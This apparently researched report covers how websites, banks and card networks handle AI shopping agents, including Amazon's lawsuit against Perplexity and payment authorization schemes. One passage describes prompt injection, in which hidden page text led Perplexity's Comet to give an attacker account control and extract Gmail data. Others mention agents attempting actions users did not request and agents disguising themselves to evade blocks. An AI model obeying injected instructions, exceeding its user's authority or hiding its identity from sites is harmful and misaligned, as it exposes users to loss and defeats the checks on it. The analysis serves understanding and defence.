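*Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026), from a financial technology newsletter, adds Bank of America, Citi and Wells Fargo to the list. *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (TokenMoment, 2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on the Financial Times, also names Bank of America and Citi. It lists Delta Air Lines too, but quotes no statement from the airline, so Delta's position is uncertain.

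According to TokenMoment, the travel site Expedia cooperates with agents while its rival Booking blocks them, and the review site Yelp wants operators to agree to terms for its data first. Beliūnas reports that the banks are negotiating to sell access, and that some of those now blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's assistant to gain access.

Agents also fail on websites whose owners never decided to refuse them. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) distinguishes deliberate blocking from blocking by anti-bot tools that mistake an agent for a scraper (software that copies pages in bulk). Customers can tell which has happened from Amazon's pop-up but not from a generic error page, so a count of failed visits would overstate how many companies have a policy against agents.

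United's ban is a contract term, which does not by itself block software. An agent that looks like a passenger may complete a booking, and Cross reports that United reserves the right to cancel any reservation made that way. A cancellation could be worse for the traveller than a block, because it might come after they have booked a hotel.

### Security reasons

The banks worry most about shared passwords. Suppose Dana gives her assistant her bank password so it can tell her when her rent has been paid. The password also lets it transfer her savings, and the bank cannot see that she meant it only to read her account. According to Dunya News, banks typically flag and block transactions by agents that log in this way, but they cannot treat those transactions as unauthorized if the customer shared the password.

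That distinction determines who bears a loss. US rules protect bank customers against unauthorized electronic transfers, but a customer who hands over a password may lose that protection. Beliūnas reports that from 24 November Wells Fargo would treat an agent's actions as the customer's own. If Dana's assistant misread an instruction and sent $2,000 to the wrong person, Dana would probably bear the loss.

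There is little evidence that agents have already done such damage. The banks' blocks drew wide attention after the news site Axios reported that some agents inside accounts had attempted actions their users had not asked for. Beliūnas notes that nobody has verified the most alarming of these claims and that the blocks began about a week before the report. Dunya News cites a person familiar with the matter who said Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents.

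Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis by a former Mozilla employee, explains how a web page can hijack an AI agent. The model receives its user's instructions and the page's text as one stream and does not reliably tell them apart, so an attacker can write instructions into a page, or hide them in a picture, and the agent may follow them. This is called prompt injection, and no complete defence exists.

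Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, hidden instructions on the page led the assistant to give the attacker control of the user's Perplexity account and to extract email from Gmail. On Amazon, a dishonest seller could put instructions in a product photo to make agents choose that product.

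Educated Guesswork doubts that this risk explains why Amazon went to court. Ordinary card fraud is easier, and browser makers regularly fix flaws that would allow attacks at least as bad. That argument is weaker for banks, because money transferred to a fraudster may be gone within minutes, while a shopper can usually return the wrong item.

### Commercial reasons

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Much of its advertising consists of sponsored products, which sellers pay to place high in search results. If Dana tells an assistant to find the cheapest suitable kettle, it can ignore these placements.

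For banks, the equivalent is money that customers leave idle. TokenMoment, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. If agents moved customers' money to wherever it earned most, the three banks might have to pay to keep it. Paying 1.5% a year on all of these deposits would cost them $24 billion annually. That is an upper limit, but even a tenth of it would be a substantial cost.

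Airlines make money by offering passengers better seats and extra bags while they book. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has openly given a commercial motive for the airline's ban, which is to avoid a new intermediary between United and its customers. United's legal reason is that passengers must make certain statements at check-in and cannot delegate them to software. That would justify stopping an agent at check-in, but not banning it from buying a ticket.

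One way to separate the motives is to ask whether a company would admit an agent that solved the security problem. Amazon required agents to identify themselves, but that would not have been enough to gain access. In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon said that it required agents to "transparently identify themselves", but it had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize the company's AI products. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon also asked Meta to remove it from Muse entirely. An Amazon spokesman told Forbes that such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision "about whether or not to participate".

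By this test, security is a stronger reason at the banks than at Amazon or United, because the banks are at least discussing terms for letting agents in. A company can also have both motives. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, says the company wants control over "authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security concern, while control over the experience is largely a commercial one.

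A shop does not need a security reason to refuse a business partner. It is harder to say whether the law will help the shop keep out a partner that its customers have invited.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet works like an ordinary browser but includes an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to give Comet a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent letters demanding that Perplexity stop, then sued in a federal court in California in November 2025. According to a summary of the complaint by Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, Amazon alleged that Comet logged in to customers' accounts, disguised its requests as ordinary browsing and put private data at risk by sending it to Perplexity's servers.

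Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Victims who lose at least $5,000 in a year can also sue under it.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using Comet to buy things on Amazon during the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Chesney called the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had.

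An earlier case supported that view. Power Ventures gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and users gave it their Facebook passwords. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and other western states, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had given it permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

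### The arguments on appeal

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, while Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). They disagreed largely about who was using Amazon's website. Perplexity compared its assistant to the Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant did far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper.

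At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. According to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker said that a 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be acting alone, because everything stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork answers that this depends on a business decision. Perplexity runs its AI model on its own servers, but it could instead ship a smaller model inside the browser that would keep shopping without that connection, and Amazon would probably have objected to that version too.

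Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity as outside advisers to the court. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked the judges to reverse the injunction. Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which visibly affected the outcome. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, points out that the judges took from it the clearest account of how Comet communicates with Amazon.

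People who defend the open web also worry about the effect on software other than AI. Educated Guesswork argues that if a website's terms could dictate which software its visitors use, a site could forbid ad blockers and sue a browser maker that includes one. The same reasoning could apply to software that translates a page or makes it readable for someone with poor sight.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, gives the opposing argument in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Amazon had clearly said it did not want these visits, and server owners need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic. But Goldman expects them to claim more of that power than they need, and he sees no easy answer.

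### The ruling of August 2026

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Its reasoning follows the path of a single purchase. If Dana asked Comet to buy a kettle on Amazon:

1. Her browser would request a page from Amazon and display it.
2. The assistant would send a screenshot and her instructions to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers would reply with the next step, such as which button to press.
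4. The assistant would press it, and her browser would send the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges held that to "access" a computer means to enter it, and that "whoever" in the law refers to a person. The assistant is a tool, "however advanced", so the one who enters is the user, who has an Amazon account. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

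The judges also applied the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's interpretation, Dana herself might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity get in.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the Ninth Circuit judges either. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, they found the claim that the assistant might miss the best price weak and abstract, and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

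Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the next day.

The lawsuit continues in the lower court, and the factual record may change. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has amended its complaint to allege that what Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit was inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted its store directly, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer apply.

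### What Amazon can still do

The ruling protects an agent only as far as it resembles Comet, and Muse does not. According to TechSpot, Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, and the customer's log-in details are kept in a separate secure store. When Muse visits a shop, the request comes from Meta's computers. The table compares the two designs.

| | Agent in the user's browser, like Comet | Agent on the operator's servers, like Muse |
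|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the website | The user's | The operator's |
| What the website can notice | Little, since the device and cookies are the user's own | A data centre's network address, unless the operator hides it |
| Anti-hacking law in the Ninth Circuit | The user accesses the site, so a claim against the operator is likely to fail | Open, and the Facebook case may favour the website |
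| Contract with the customer | The website can ban agents | The website can ban agents |

The same purchase for the same customer could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on where the browser runs. This is odd if the aim is to protect Amazon's customers, because they face prompt injection with either design.

The boundary is uncertain even for agents in the user's browser. Cooley notes that the outcome might change if an AI company exercised more control over its agent. Educated Guesswork gives the extreme example of a browser maker that sends its own commands through its users' computers to collect data none of them asked for. The requests would come from the users' machines, but few technologists would say the users were visiting the site.

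In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, a contract that binds its customers. Enforcing it could mean closing Dana's account or, in theory, suing her, though few shops would want to sue people who are trying to buy from them.

A contract is easier to enforce against a company that has accepted it. hiQ, a data firm, won an appeals ruling that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in 2022 hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, Ropes & Gray reports. Amazon could also sue an operator without having a contract with it, for example for interfering with Amazon's servers, inducing Amazon's customers to break their agreements, or bypassing its technical locks. The judges took no position on these claims, according to WSGR Data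 Advisor, a law firm's blog. Goldman recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy up concert tickets.

The ruling also did not require Amazon to admit any agent. Amazon can still block the agents it recognises, as it did with Muse ten days after the court refused the rehearing. The decision concerns only the early stage of one case in one part of the country, and another appeals court could read the CFAA differently.

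### Why a refusal can encourage agents to hide

Law and technology now both push operators to run their agents in the user's browser. WSGR Data Advisor concludes that operators should avoid direct connections between their own computers and other companies' websites, and an operator can follow this advice by putting its agent in the browser. That is also where a website has the most trouble telling the agent from the customer.

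A blanket refusal strengthens the incentive for agents to hide that they are agents. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 purchases at a shop that admits none of them. If they identify themselves, all 1,000 fail. If they hide and the shop detects 30%, 700 succeed. Even if the shop detects 90%, 100 succeed, so agents still do better by hiding. The shop could threaten to close the accounts of customers whose agents it catches, but a cautious operator would then avoid the shop.

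An operator has no reason to prove anything about its agent if the shop will refuse it anyway. If the shop instead admits agents that identify themselves and keep to its conditions, declaring yields 1,000 purchases and hiding yields 700, and each improvement in detection makes hiding less attractive. Chrome's "Not secure" label rewarded compliance in the same way.

Browsers have the longest record of this behaviour. Websites often withheld features from browsers they did not recognise, so browser makers added one another's names to their user-agent text, and Chrome's still contains "Mozilla" and "Safari". Vivaldi, a small browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's text unchanged, and Brave often does something similar, according to Educated Guesswork. Neither needed a dishonest motive, since websites would have worked less well for its users if it had identified itself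 truthfully.

Perplexity's conduct fits the pattern but doesn't prove that Amazon's refusal caused the disguise. Perplexity may have wanted to use Chrome's user-agent text even without the refusal, for the same reason as Vivaldi. Companies that collect data in bulk hide more actively. Google has sued SerpApi, which sells copies of search results, alleging that it sends false user-agent text and routes requests through other addresses to look like ordinary visitors.

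Agents that identify themselves are the easiest to refuse. According to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Amazon added rules in November 2025 against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page to answer someone's question. Amazon also added a rule against OpenAI's search crawler. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the two bots helped answer around 50 million shopping queries a day.

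However, some large operators are cooperating with websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests even though this makes it easier to block, and Meta is working on an official route into banks that have shut out agents using shared passwords. Large operators have reasons to cooperate that small ones lack. They run agents from data centres that websites can recognise, they need the companies that run those websites as business partners, and they would lose more from a lawsuit. A refusal can therefore lead them to negotiate for access.

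Schwab's experience is harder to interpret. Wurster gets a daily report of how often the company blocks agents and says the number is "not many", because customers are not yet using agents for their finances. But the report can count only the agents that Schwab recognised, so a low number could equally mean that most agents are passing as customers.

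## How card networks could require authorization for agents' purchases

When one shop refuses an agent, the agent can try another, but a card network could set terms for purchases at nearly all shops. Visa's cards work at more than 175 million merchant locations, according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*. In October 2015 the US networks used their reach to make merchants pay for fraud that a chip-card terminal would have prevented. They could likewise make merchants pay for fraud in purchases by unregistered agents. So far the networks have built ways to register agents and record users' limits, but they do not require merchants to demand registration or recorded limits.

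### The chip-card liability shift

A card's magnetic stripe carries the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes copied data almost useless. The chip helps only if the merchant's terminal can read it. US merchants had little reason to buy such terminals before 2015, because the bank that issued the card (the issuer) paid for counterfeit fraud in shops.

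The networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that this would change on 1 October 2015, according to a briefing from the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank. From then on, the merchant would pay if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips. The issuer would still pay if both sides had adopted chips, or if neither had. A rule that moves the cost of fraud to whichever party failed to use the safer method is called a liability shift. Governments often drove the change to chips in other countries, but the payments industry led it in the United States.

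Unlike a browser warning, the shift didn't interrupt anyone's purchase. Customers could still swipe a card at an old terminal, and the merchant was billed for the penalty later. On debit cards from networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud cost about nine cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015. At that rate, a shop with $1 million of such sales would expect to lose $900 a year. A jeweller would probably lose more than a café. The risk to any shop without a chip terminal also grew as other shops upgraded, because criminals had fewer places to use counterfeit cards.

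Visa (2019) counted 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million, or 80% of storefronts, in June 2019. If the number of storefronts was similar in both years, only about 8% accepted chip cards when the rule took effect, despite more than three years' notice. Visa (2016) counted 1.46 million a year later. Most merchants therefore seem to have waited until they faced the cost, although late equipment deliveries may also have delayed some.

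The networks' rules reach merchants through their contracts with the banks or processors that handle their card payments. These contracts also require merchants to follow PCI DSS, the industry's security standard for anyone who stores or handles card numbers. A merchant that ignores the standard can face extra charges and may eventually lose the ability to take cards, even where no law requires compliance.

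### What happened to fraud

Visa reported that by March 2019, losses to counterfeit cards had fallen by 87% at merchants that had fully upgraded and by 62% across all US merchants. For debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but it was back up to 9.1 cents in 2021. It was 8.0 cents in 2023, according to an update from the Kansas City Fed. Australia and France had rates of about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

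One likely reason is that US cards kept their magnetic stripes. The networks left the stripe in place so that existing payments would keep working, but this also let criminals keep using it. A criminal can copy a stripe with a device hidden in a card reader, put the data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and let the terminal fall back to the stripe. An attacker who forces a browser back to HTTP exploits the same kind of fallback.

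Chips also do nothing to prevent fraud in online purchases. A Federal Reserve survey found that the fraud rate on purchases made without the card present rose by more than three basis points between 2015 and 2016, to 15.45, while in-person fraud fell. The overall rate barely changed, from 13.55 to 13.46, according to ABA Banking Journal (2018). Chips probably did not cause most of the online rise. Another Kansas City Fed briefing, on debit cards, found that online fraud was already growing before October 2015 and grew no faster afterwards, whereas many other countries saw a surge.

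The shift moved losses from issuers to merchants. Between 2015 and 2021, the rate of in-person fraud losses on the larger debit networks rose to 7.9 basis points for merchants and fell to 4.3 for issuers.

### Why fuel stations got more time

Visa originally gave fuel stations two years longer than shops to put chip readers in their pumps. In December 2016 it postponed that deadline from 2017 to October 2020. The reasons quoted in Krebs on Security (2016) were that some old pumps needed replacing, which required specialist contractors and breaking into concrete, and that approved equipment was still in short supply. Pumps also accounted for only about 1.3% of US payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Delays EMV Activation Date For Automated Fuel Dispensers*.

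In the meantime, Visa monitored fuel stations for unusually high counterfeit fraud (Visa, *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed*). The networks then moved the date again, to April 2021, after the retailers' association NACS asked for relief during the pandemic. All four major networks agreed to the delay (Blom 2020, *Card Firms Postpone EMV Deadline*).

Fuel stations therefore got five and a half years longer than shops. Card networks have more reason than browser makers to consider what compliance costs, because merchants pay fees on card purchases and have trade associations that lobby for them.

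### How the agent schemes work

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and launched it in October 2025. The protocol uses the request signatures of Web Bot Auth, but Visa decides which agents to approve and keeps a directory of their keys. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, an approved agent can send a merchant three signed items. One proves that Visa has approved the agent, another links the agent to a customer, and the third contains a hash of the payment details. According to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, a label in the request signature shows whether the agent is only browsing or intends to pay.

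A companion service, Visa Intelligent Commerce, handles the payment. It stores controls based on the user's instructions and gives the agent a token, a substitute for the card number that Visa ties to that agent. Small operators can get tokens through an intermediary, much as small websites get certificates through their hosts.

Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* says the company registers and verifies agents before they may transact on its network. Each registered agent pays with its own "agentic" tokens. A user who stops trusting one assistant can cancel its tokens without affecting the others, according to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links the customer's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open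 Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that all parties could consult this record in a dispute.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, focuses on the user's permission, using signed statements called mandates that nobody can alter without detection. FBT Gibbons describes an intent mandate, which records what the user wants, and a cart mandate, which fixes the exact purchase. Chargeflow, which sells tools for fighting payment disputes, instead describes a checkout mandate with the purchase details and the user's consent, and a payment mandate for a specific amount, in *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Under either description, text hidden on a web page cannot change terms the user has already signed, but it could still steer the agent to a poor purchase within those terms.

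### Buying the $100 ticket

Suppose that the operator of Dana's assistant has registered with Visa. In outline, the purchase would go as follows:

1. **Card.** Dana adds her card to the assistant. After checks that she is the cardholder, Visa issues a token that only this assistant can use.
2. **Permission.** Dana approves an instruction to buy one ticket to Boston on Friday for at most $100, with an expiry date. She confirms it with a passkey, a signing key on her phone that she unlocks with her fingerprint or face.
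3. **Search.** The assistant looks up fares, signing its requests with the label for browsing.
4. **Order.** It picks a $94 fare and sends a request with the label for paying, the payment details and information that helps the railway find Dana's customer account.
5. **The railway's check.** The railway, or a content network acting for it, looks up the assistant's key in Visa's directory. It then checks the signatures and whether the payment details match the signed hash.
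6. **The network's check.** The railway's bank sends the token and the amount to Visa, which compares the purchase with Dana's instructions.
7. **The issuer's decision.** Dana's bank receives the railway's name, the amount and a token that it can link to the assistant, and it approves or declines the payment.

In principle, this answers all four of the railway's questions: who operates the agent, whom it acts for, what that person allowed and whether the purchase falls within those limits. The last answer is only partial, because a card payment normally gives the issuer the amount and the merchant but not the contents of the basket. A consulting paper from Visa lists structured cart data among the things that agent payments still need. Without that data, Dana's bank might be unable to tell a $94 ticket to Baltimore from the $94 ticket to Boston.

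The railway knows the destination, but it needs Dana's signed terms to check it against. Mandates and Verifiable Intent are meant to supply those terms. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes three levels of integration, and the most advanced includes rejecting requests that fall outside the customer's stated intent.

### If the assistant chooses a $140 ticket

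The result depends on how the assistant pays:

| Payment method | What happens to the $140 purchase |
|---|---|
| Visa token with a $100 limit | Visa's network should reject it before the payment goes through |
| AP2 mandate for at most $100 | Any party that checks the mandate can refuse the order |
| Virtual card with a $100 cap | The issuer declines it, even if the railway does not know that an agent is buying |
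| Dana's ordinary card number | It goes through as if Dana had typed the number herself |

An issuer or network handles every payment made with the card or token, so it can also keep a running total of spending, which separate railways cannot. The investment company Robinhood already caps spending on its cards for AI agents, with a default of $100 a month for each agent provider, according to ConductAtlas.

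The limit on total spending also has to hold when purchases happen simultaneously. In *Provable Authority*, a proposal from the identity company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out that two requests can be checked against the same balance at once and together exceed it. They propose reserving the money before approving either request. They also note that an agent can produce a valid signature after its user has withdrawn or changed its authority, so somebody has to check the current permission at the moment of payment.

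### Know Your Agent and the first pilots

Banks must check their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International said they had begun work on an equivalent for agents. Their Know-Your-Agent framework would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise agents that another participant trusts. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convened.

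Each participant would keep its own approval process and risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Mastercard could therefore approve an operator that Visa had rejected. The initiative makes it easier to support several schemes, but the announcement did not require anyone to support any of them.

Two pilots followed in November 2026. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes how Visa, the finance software company BILL and the invoicing company Billtrust let agents pay invoices the buyer had approved. Billtrust recognises the agent through the Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL then completes the payment.

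In the other pilot, an agent from Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, managed euros under a digitally signed mandate. The euros were in an account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and no cards were used. Kinexys checked the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with the mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out a currency trade, refer it to a person or refuse it. This was a full test of authorization, but easier than Dana's ticket because it involved one customer, one bank and a narrow task with written limits.

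ChatGPT Wallet, the newest product for consumers, does not give an agent open-ended authority to spend. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to Chargeflow, the user approves each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, and must approve it again if the merchant, items, amount or delivery details change. Dana would see the $140 price before paying, but she would have to be available when the assistant found a ticket.

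### Whether agents have to register

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa introduced its framework for agents' purchases on 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow's summary of the 24 October edition, a provider of agent payments must obtain the cardholder's consent and check their identity before its agent stores a card. The agent must use the card's token and buy only within criteria the cardholder has set. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from the programme.

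*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, interprets Visa's rules as requiring such providers to register and mentions network fines for participants that do not comply. But according to Visa's website, these rules govern the financial institutions in its system. A company whose assistant types a customer's card number into a checkout form may have no agreement with Visa, and others in the payment chain may not know that an agent was involved.

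Mastercard's registration requirement has a similar limit. Mastercard can withhold agentic tokens from an unregistered agent, but the agent can still pay with an ordinary card number. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. The first level in Mastercard's guide for merchants covers making a shop's pages easy for agents to use, including agents that fill in forms, and requires no proof of identity. Merchants start checking agents' signatures at the second level.

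Agents must therefore be registered to use the networks' agent schemes, but merchants can choose whether to take part and operators can bypass the schemes. Neither network has published a rule that requires banks to decline purchases by unregistered agents or penalises merchants for accepting them. Visa omits some security details from its public rulebook, so an unpublished rule is possible, but a penalty that merchants had not heard of would be unlikely to change their behaviour.

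European law comes closer to refusing such purchases by default. Its rules on strong customer authentication require extra proof of identity for many online payments. Suresh, who heads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that these rules can stop an agent from completing a purchase at all.

FBT Gibbons explains how this happens with 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for checking online customers. The issuer's software examines up to 150 pieces of data, including the device, its location and how the person types. An agent in a data centre looks suspicious, so the issuer asks for a biometric check or a code sent by text message. The agent cannot supply either, so the purchase fails. An agent in Dana's own browser might pass, because it uses her device.

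In July 2026 Visa announced live purchases by agents at four European merchants, with more than 30 issuers taking part, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. Visa says cardholders approved these purchases with passkeys that meet the European requirements. Under European law, many payments fail without proof of the cardholder's approval, and the network supplies a proof that registered agents can use.

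### Who bears the loss in a dispute

A cardholder who disputes a purchase asks the issuer to reverse it. If the issuer agrees, it can recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback. The merchant already normally bears the loss from online fraud, but the issuer bears it if the purchase passed 3-D Secure, and usually if a verified agent paid with a properly issued token.

| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss |
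|---|---|
| Fraud with a card number typed in by an agent | The merchant, unless the purchase passed 3-D Secure |
| Fraud through a verified agent's token | The issuer |
| An agent buys the wrong item or pays too much | The merchant if the customer wins the dispute, otherwise the customer |
| A registered agent makes a mistake with an American Express card | American Express protects eligible cardholders, but its announcement does not say what merchants pay |

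Disputes over an agent's mistakes are harder to settle than disputes over fraud. TinyFish reports that Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for a registered provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Read literally, this liability rule covers even the $140 ticket, although an agent that bought it would have broken Visa's separate requirement to keep to the cardholder's criteria. Visa has no special procedure for such a dispute, and Chargeflow notes that Visa does not tell issuers how to weigh the liability rule.

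US law gives Dana different rights depending on her card. According to Goodwin, if she gives an agent her debit card, the law presumes that she authorized its payments, even those beyond her instructions, as it would if she had shared her bank password. With a credit card, she can also dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin considers the split of liability between customers and banks largely settled, but the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says that the application of existing protections to agents' payments is uncertain. The CBA's more cautious view seems safer because regulators have not yet applied the law's definitions to AI agents.

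The credit card rule gives a customer who merely dislikes what an agent chose a reason to claim that the item was not as agreed. The merchant may then lose the sale as well as paying dispute fees. The merchant also has less evidence than usual, because the device and browsing records may belong to the agent's operator. A signed mandate could help, but TinyFish found neither a field for one nor a dispute category for agents in the networks' public dispute guides.

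The card networks' rules do not make the operator liable for chargebacks, even though it has the most control over an agent's mistakes. Dana could still claim that the operator broke its contract or exceeded the authority she gave it. In Goodwin's example, an agent follows the user's instructions but books a flight connection that leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Large merchants can require operators by contract to cover such losses, but small ones often cannot.

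### How likely an agent liability shift is

Suresh writes that "no liability shift exists yet". EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has set up a task force on agents' payments, but it is still exploring what those standards could support.

Repeating the 2015 rule would be difficult because online merchants already bear most fraud losses, so the networks cannot threaten to shift those losses to them. The networks can offer to relieve merchants of losses if they accept only verified agents, and existing token rules largely do this for fraud. Such relief has a mixed record. 3-D Secure has long let US merchants pass fraud losses to issuers, yet the Kansas City Fed found that it had spread much less widely in the United States than in Europe or Australia. An extra check can lose a merchant sales, which may outweigh the savings from avoiding fraud losses.

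To penalise only unregistered agents, card networks would also need a way to detect them. In 2015 they could tell from the payment data whether the terminal had read the chip. But a purchase without an agent token could come from a person or an unregistered agent, just as an unsigned web request could, so a rule that penalised missing tokens would hit ordinary online shopping.

Merchants may nonetheless start to demand proof for their own protection. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, expects in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that merchants without an accepted proof of authorization will use fraud controls and bot detection that block agents. Visa's limits on disputes could give merchants more reason to do so. In the United States and several other regions, a merchant can attract Visa's scrutiny if fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its online sales and number at least 1,500 a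 month. Chargeflow describes a hypothetical merchant with disputes on 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agents' orders. If agents placed 10% of all orders, the combined rate would be 1.14%. At 20%, it would be 1.68%, and the merchant would have a good reason to turn away agents without proof.

The most plausible next step is a clearer rule that issuers bear fraud losses on verified agents' purchases, since this would mostly confirm current practice. Making operators pay for their agents' mistakes would charge the party best able to prevent them. Visa could add this requirement to its registration terms, but that would give operators a reason to leave the scheme and have their agents type in card numbers instead. American Express can adopt rules on mistakes faster because it issues many of its own cards, whereas Visa and Mastercard have to get thousands of banks to go along.

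The liability shift for chip cards took effect three to four years after the networks announced it. With the same notice, a shift for agents' purchases announced in early 2027 would begin in 2030 or 2031. It could come sooner, because agents need new software rather than new terminals; Google gave bulk email senders only four months to meet its new requirements. Governments may act before the networks do. The UK Treasury closed its consultation on agents' payments on 6 October 2026 but had not published a response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

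### Bank transfers, stablecoins and actions without a payment

Even a strict card rule would not cover bank transfers, which do not go through the card networks and so are not subject to the networks' chargebacks and token rules. For business payments and wire transfers in the United States, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even if it was unauthorized. A company whose agent can pass that procedure therefore has to set the agent's limits itself.

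Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, offer even less protection. Under x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website responds to an agent's request with a demand for payment, and the agent sends back a signed stablecoin payment without a person having to take part. FBT Gibbons notes that the payment settles instantly and that the customer has no right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they usually do so only when a court or government requires it.

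The card networks are trying to extend their schemes to this kind of payment. Visa is working with Coinbase to make the Trusted Agent Protocol compatible with x402. In June 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, which lets agents make rapid automatic payments within a set budget. Operators can still use stablecoins without either scheme, so some merchants and agents might leave the card networks if card rules became too strict.

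Many actions that could harm Dana involve no payment. Her assistant might cancel next week's trip, give her passport number to a fraudulent website or send a private email to the wrong person. A card network would have no part in these actions, so it couldn't check her permission or reverse the result.

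## How clouds and API providers could require authorization for agents

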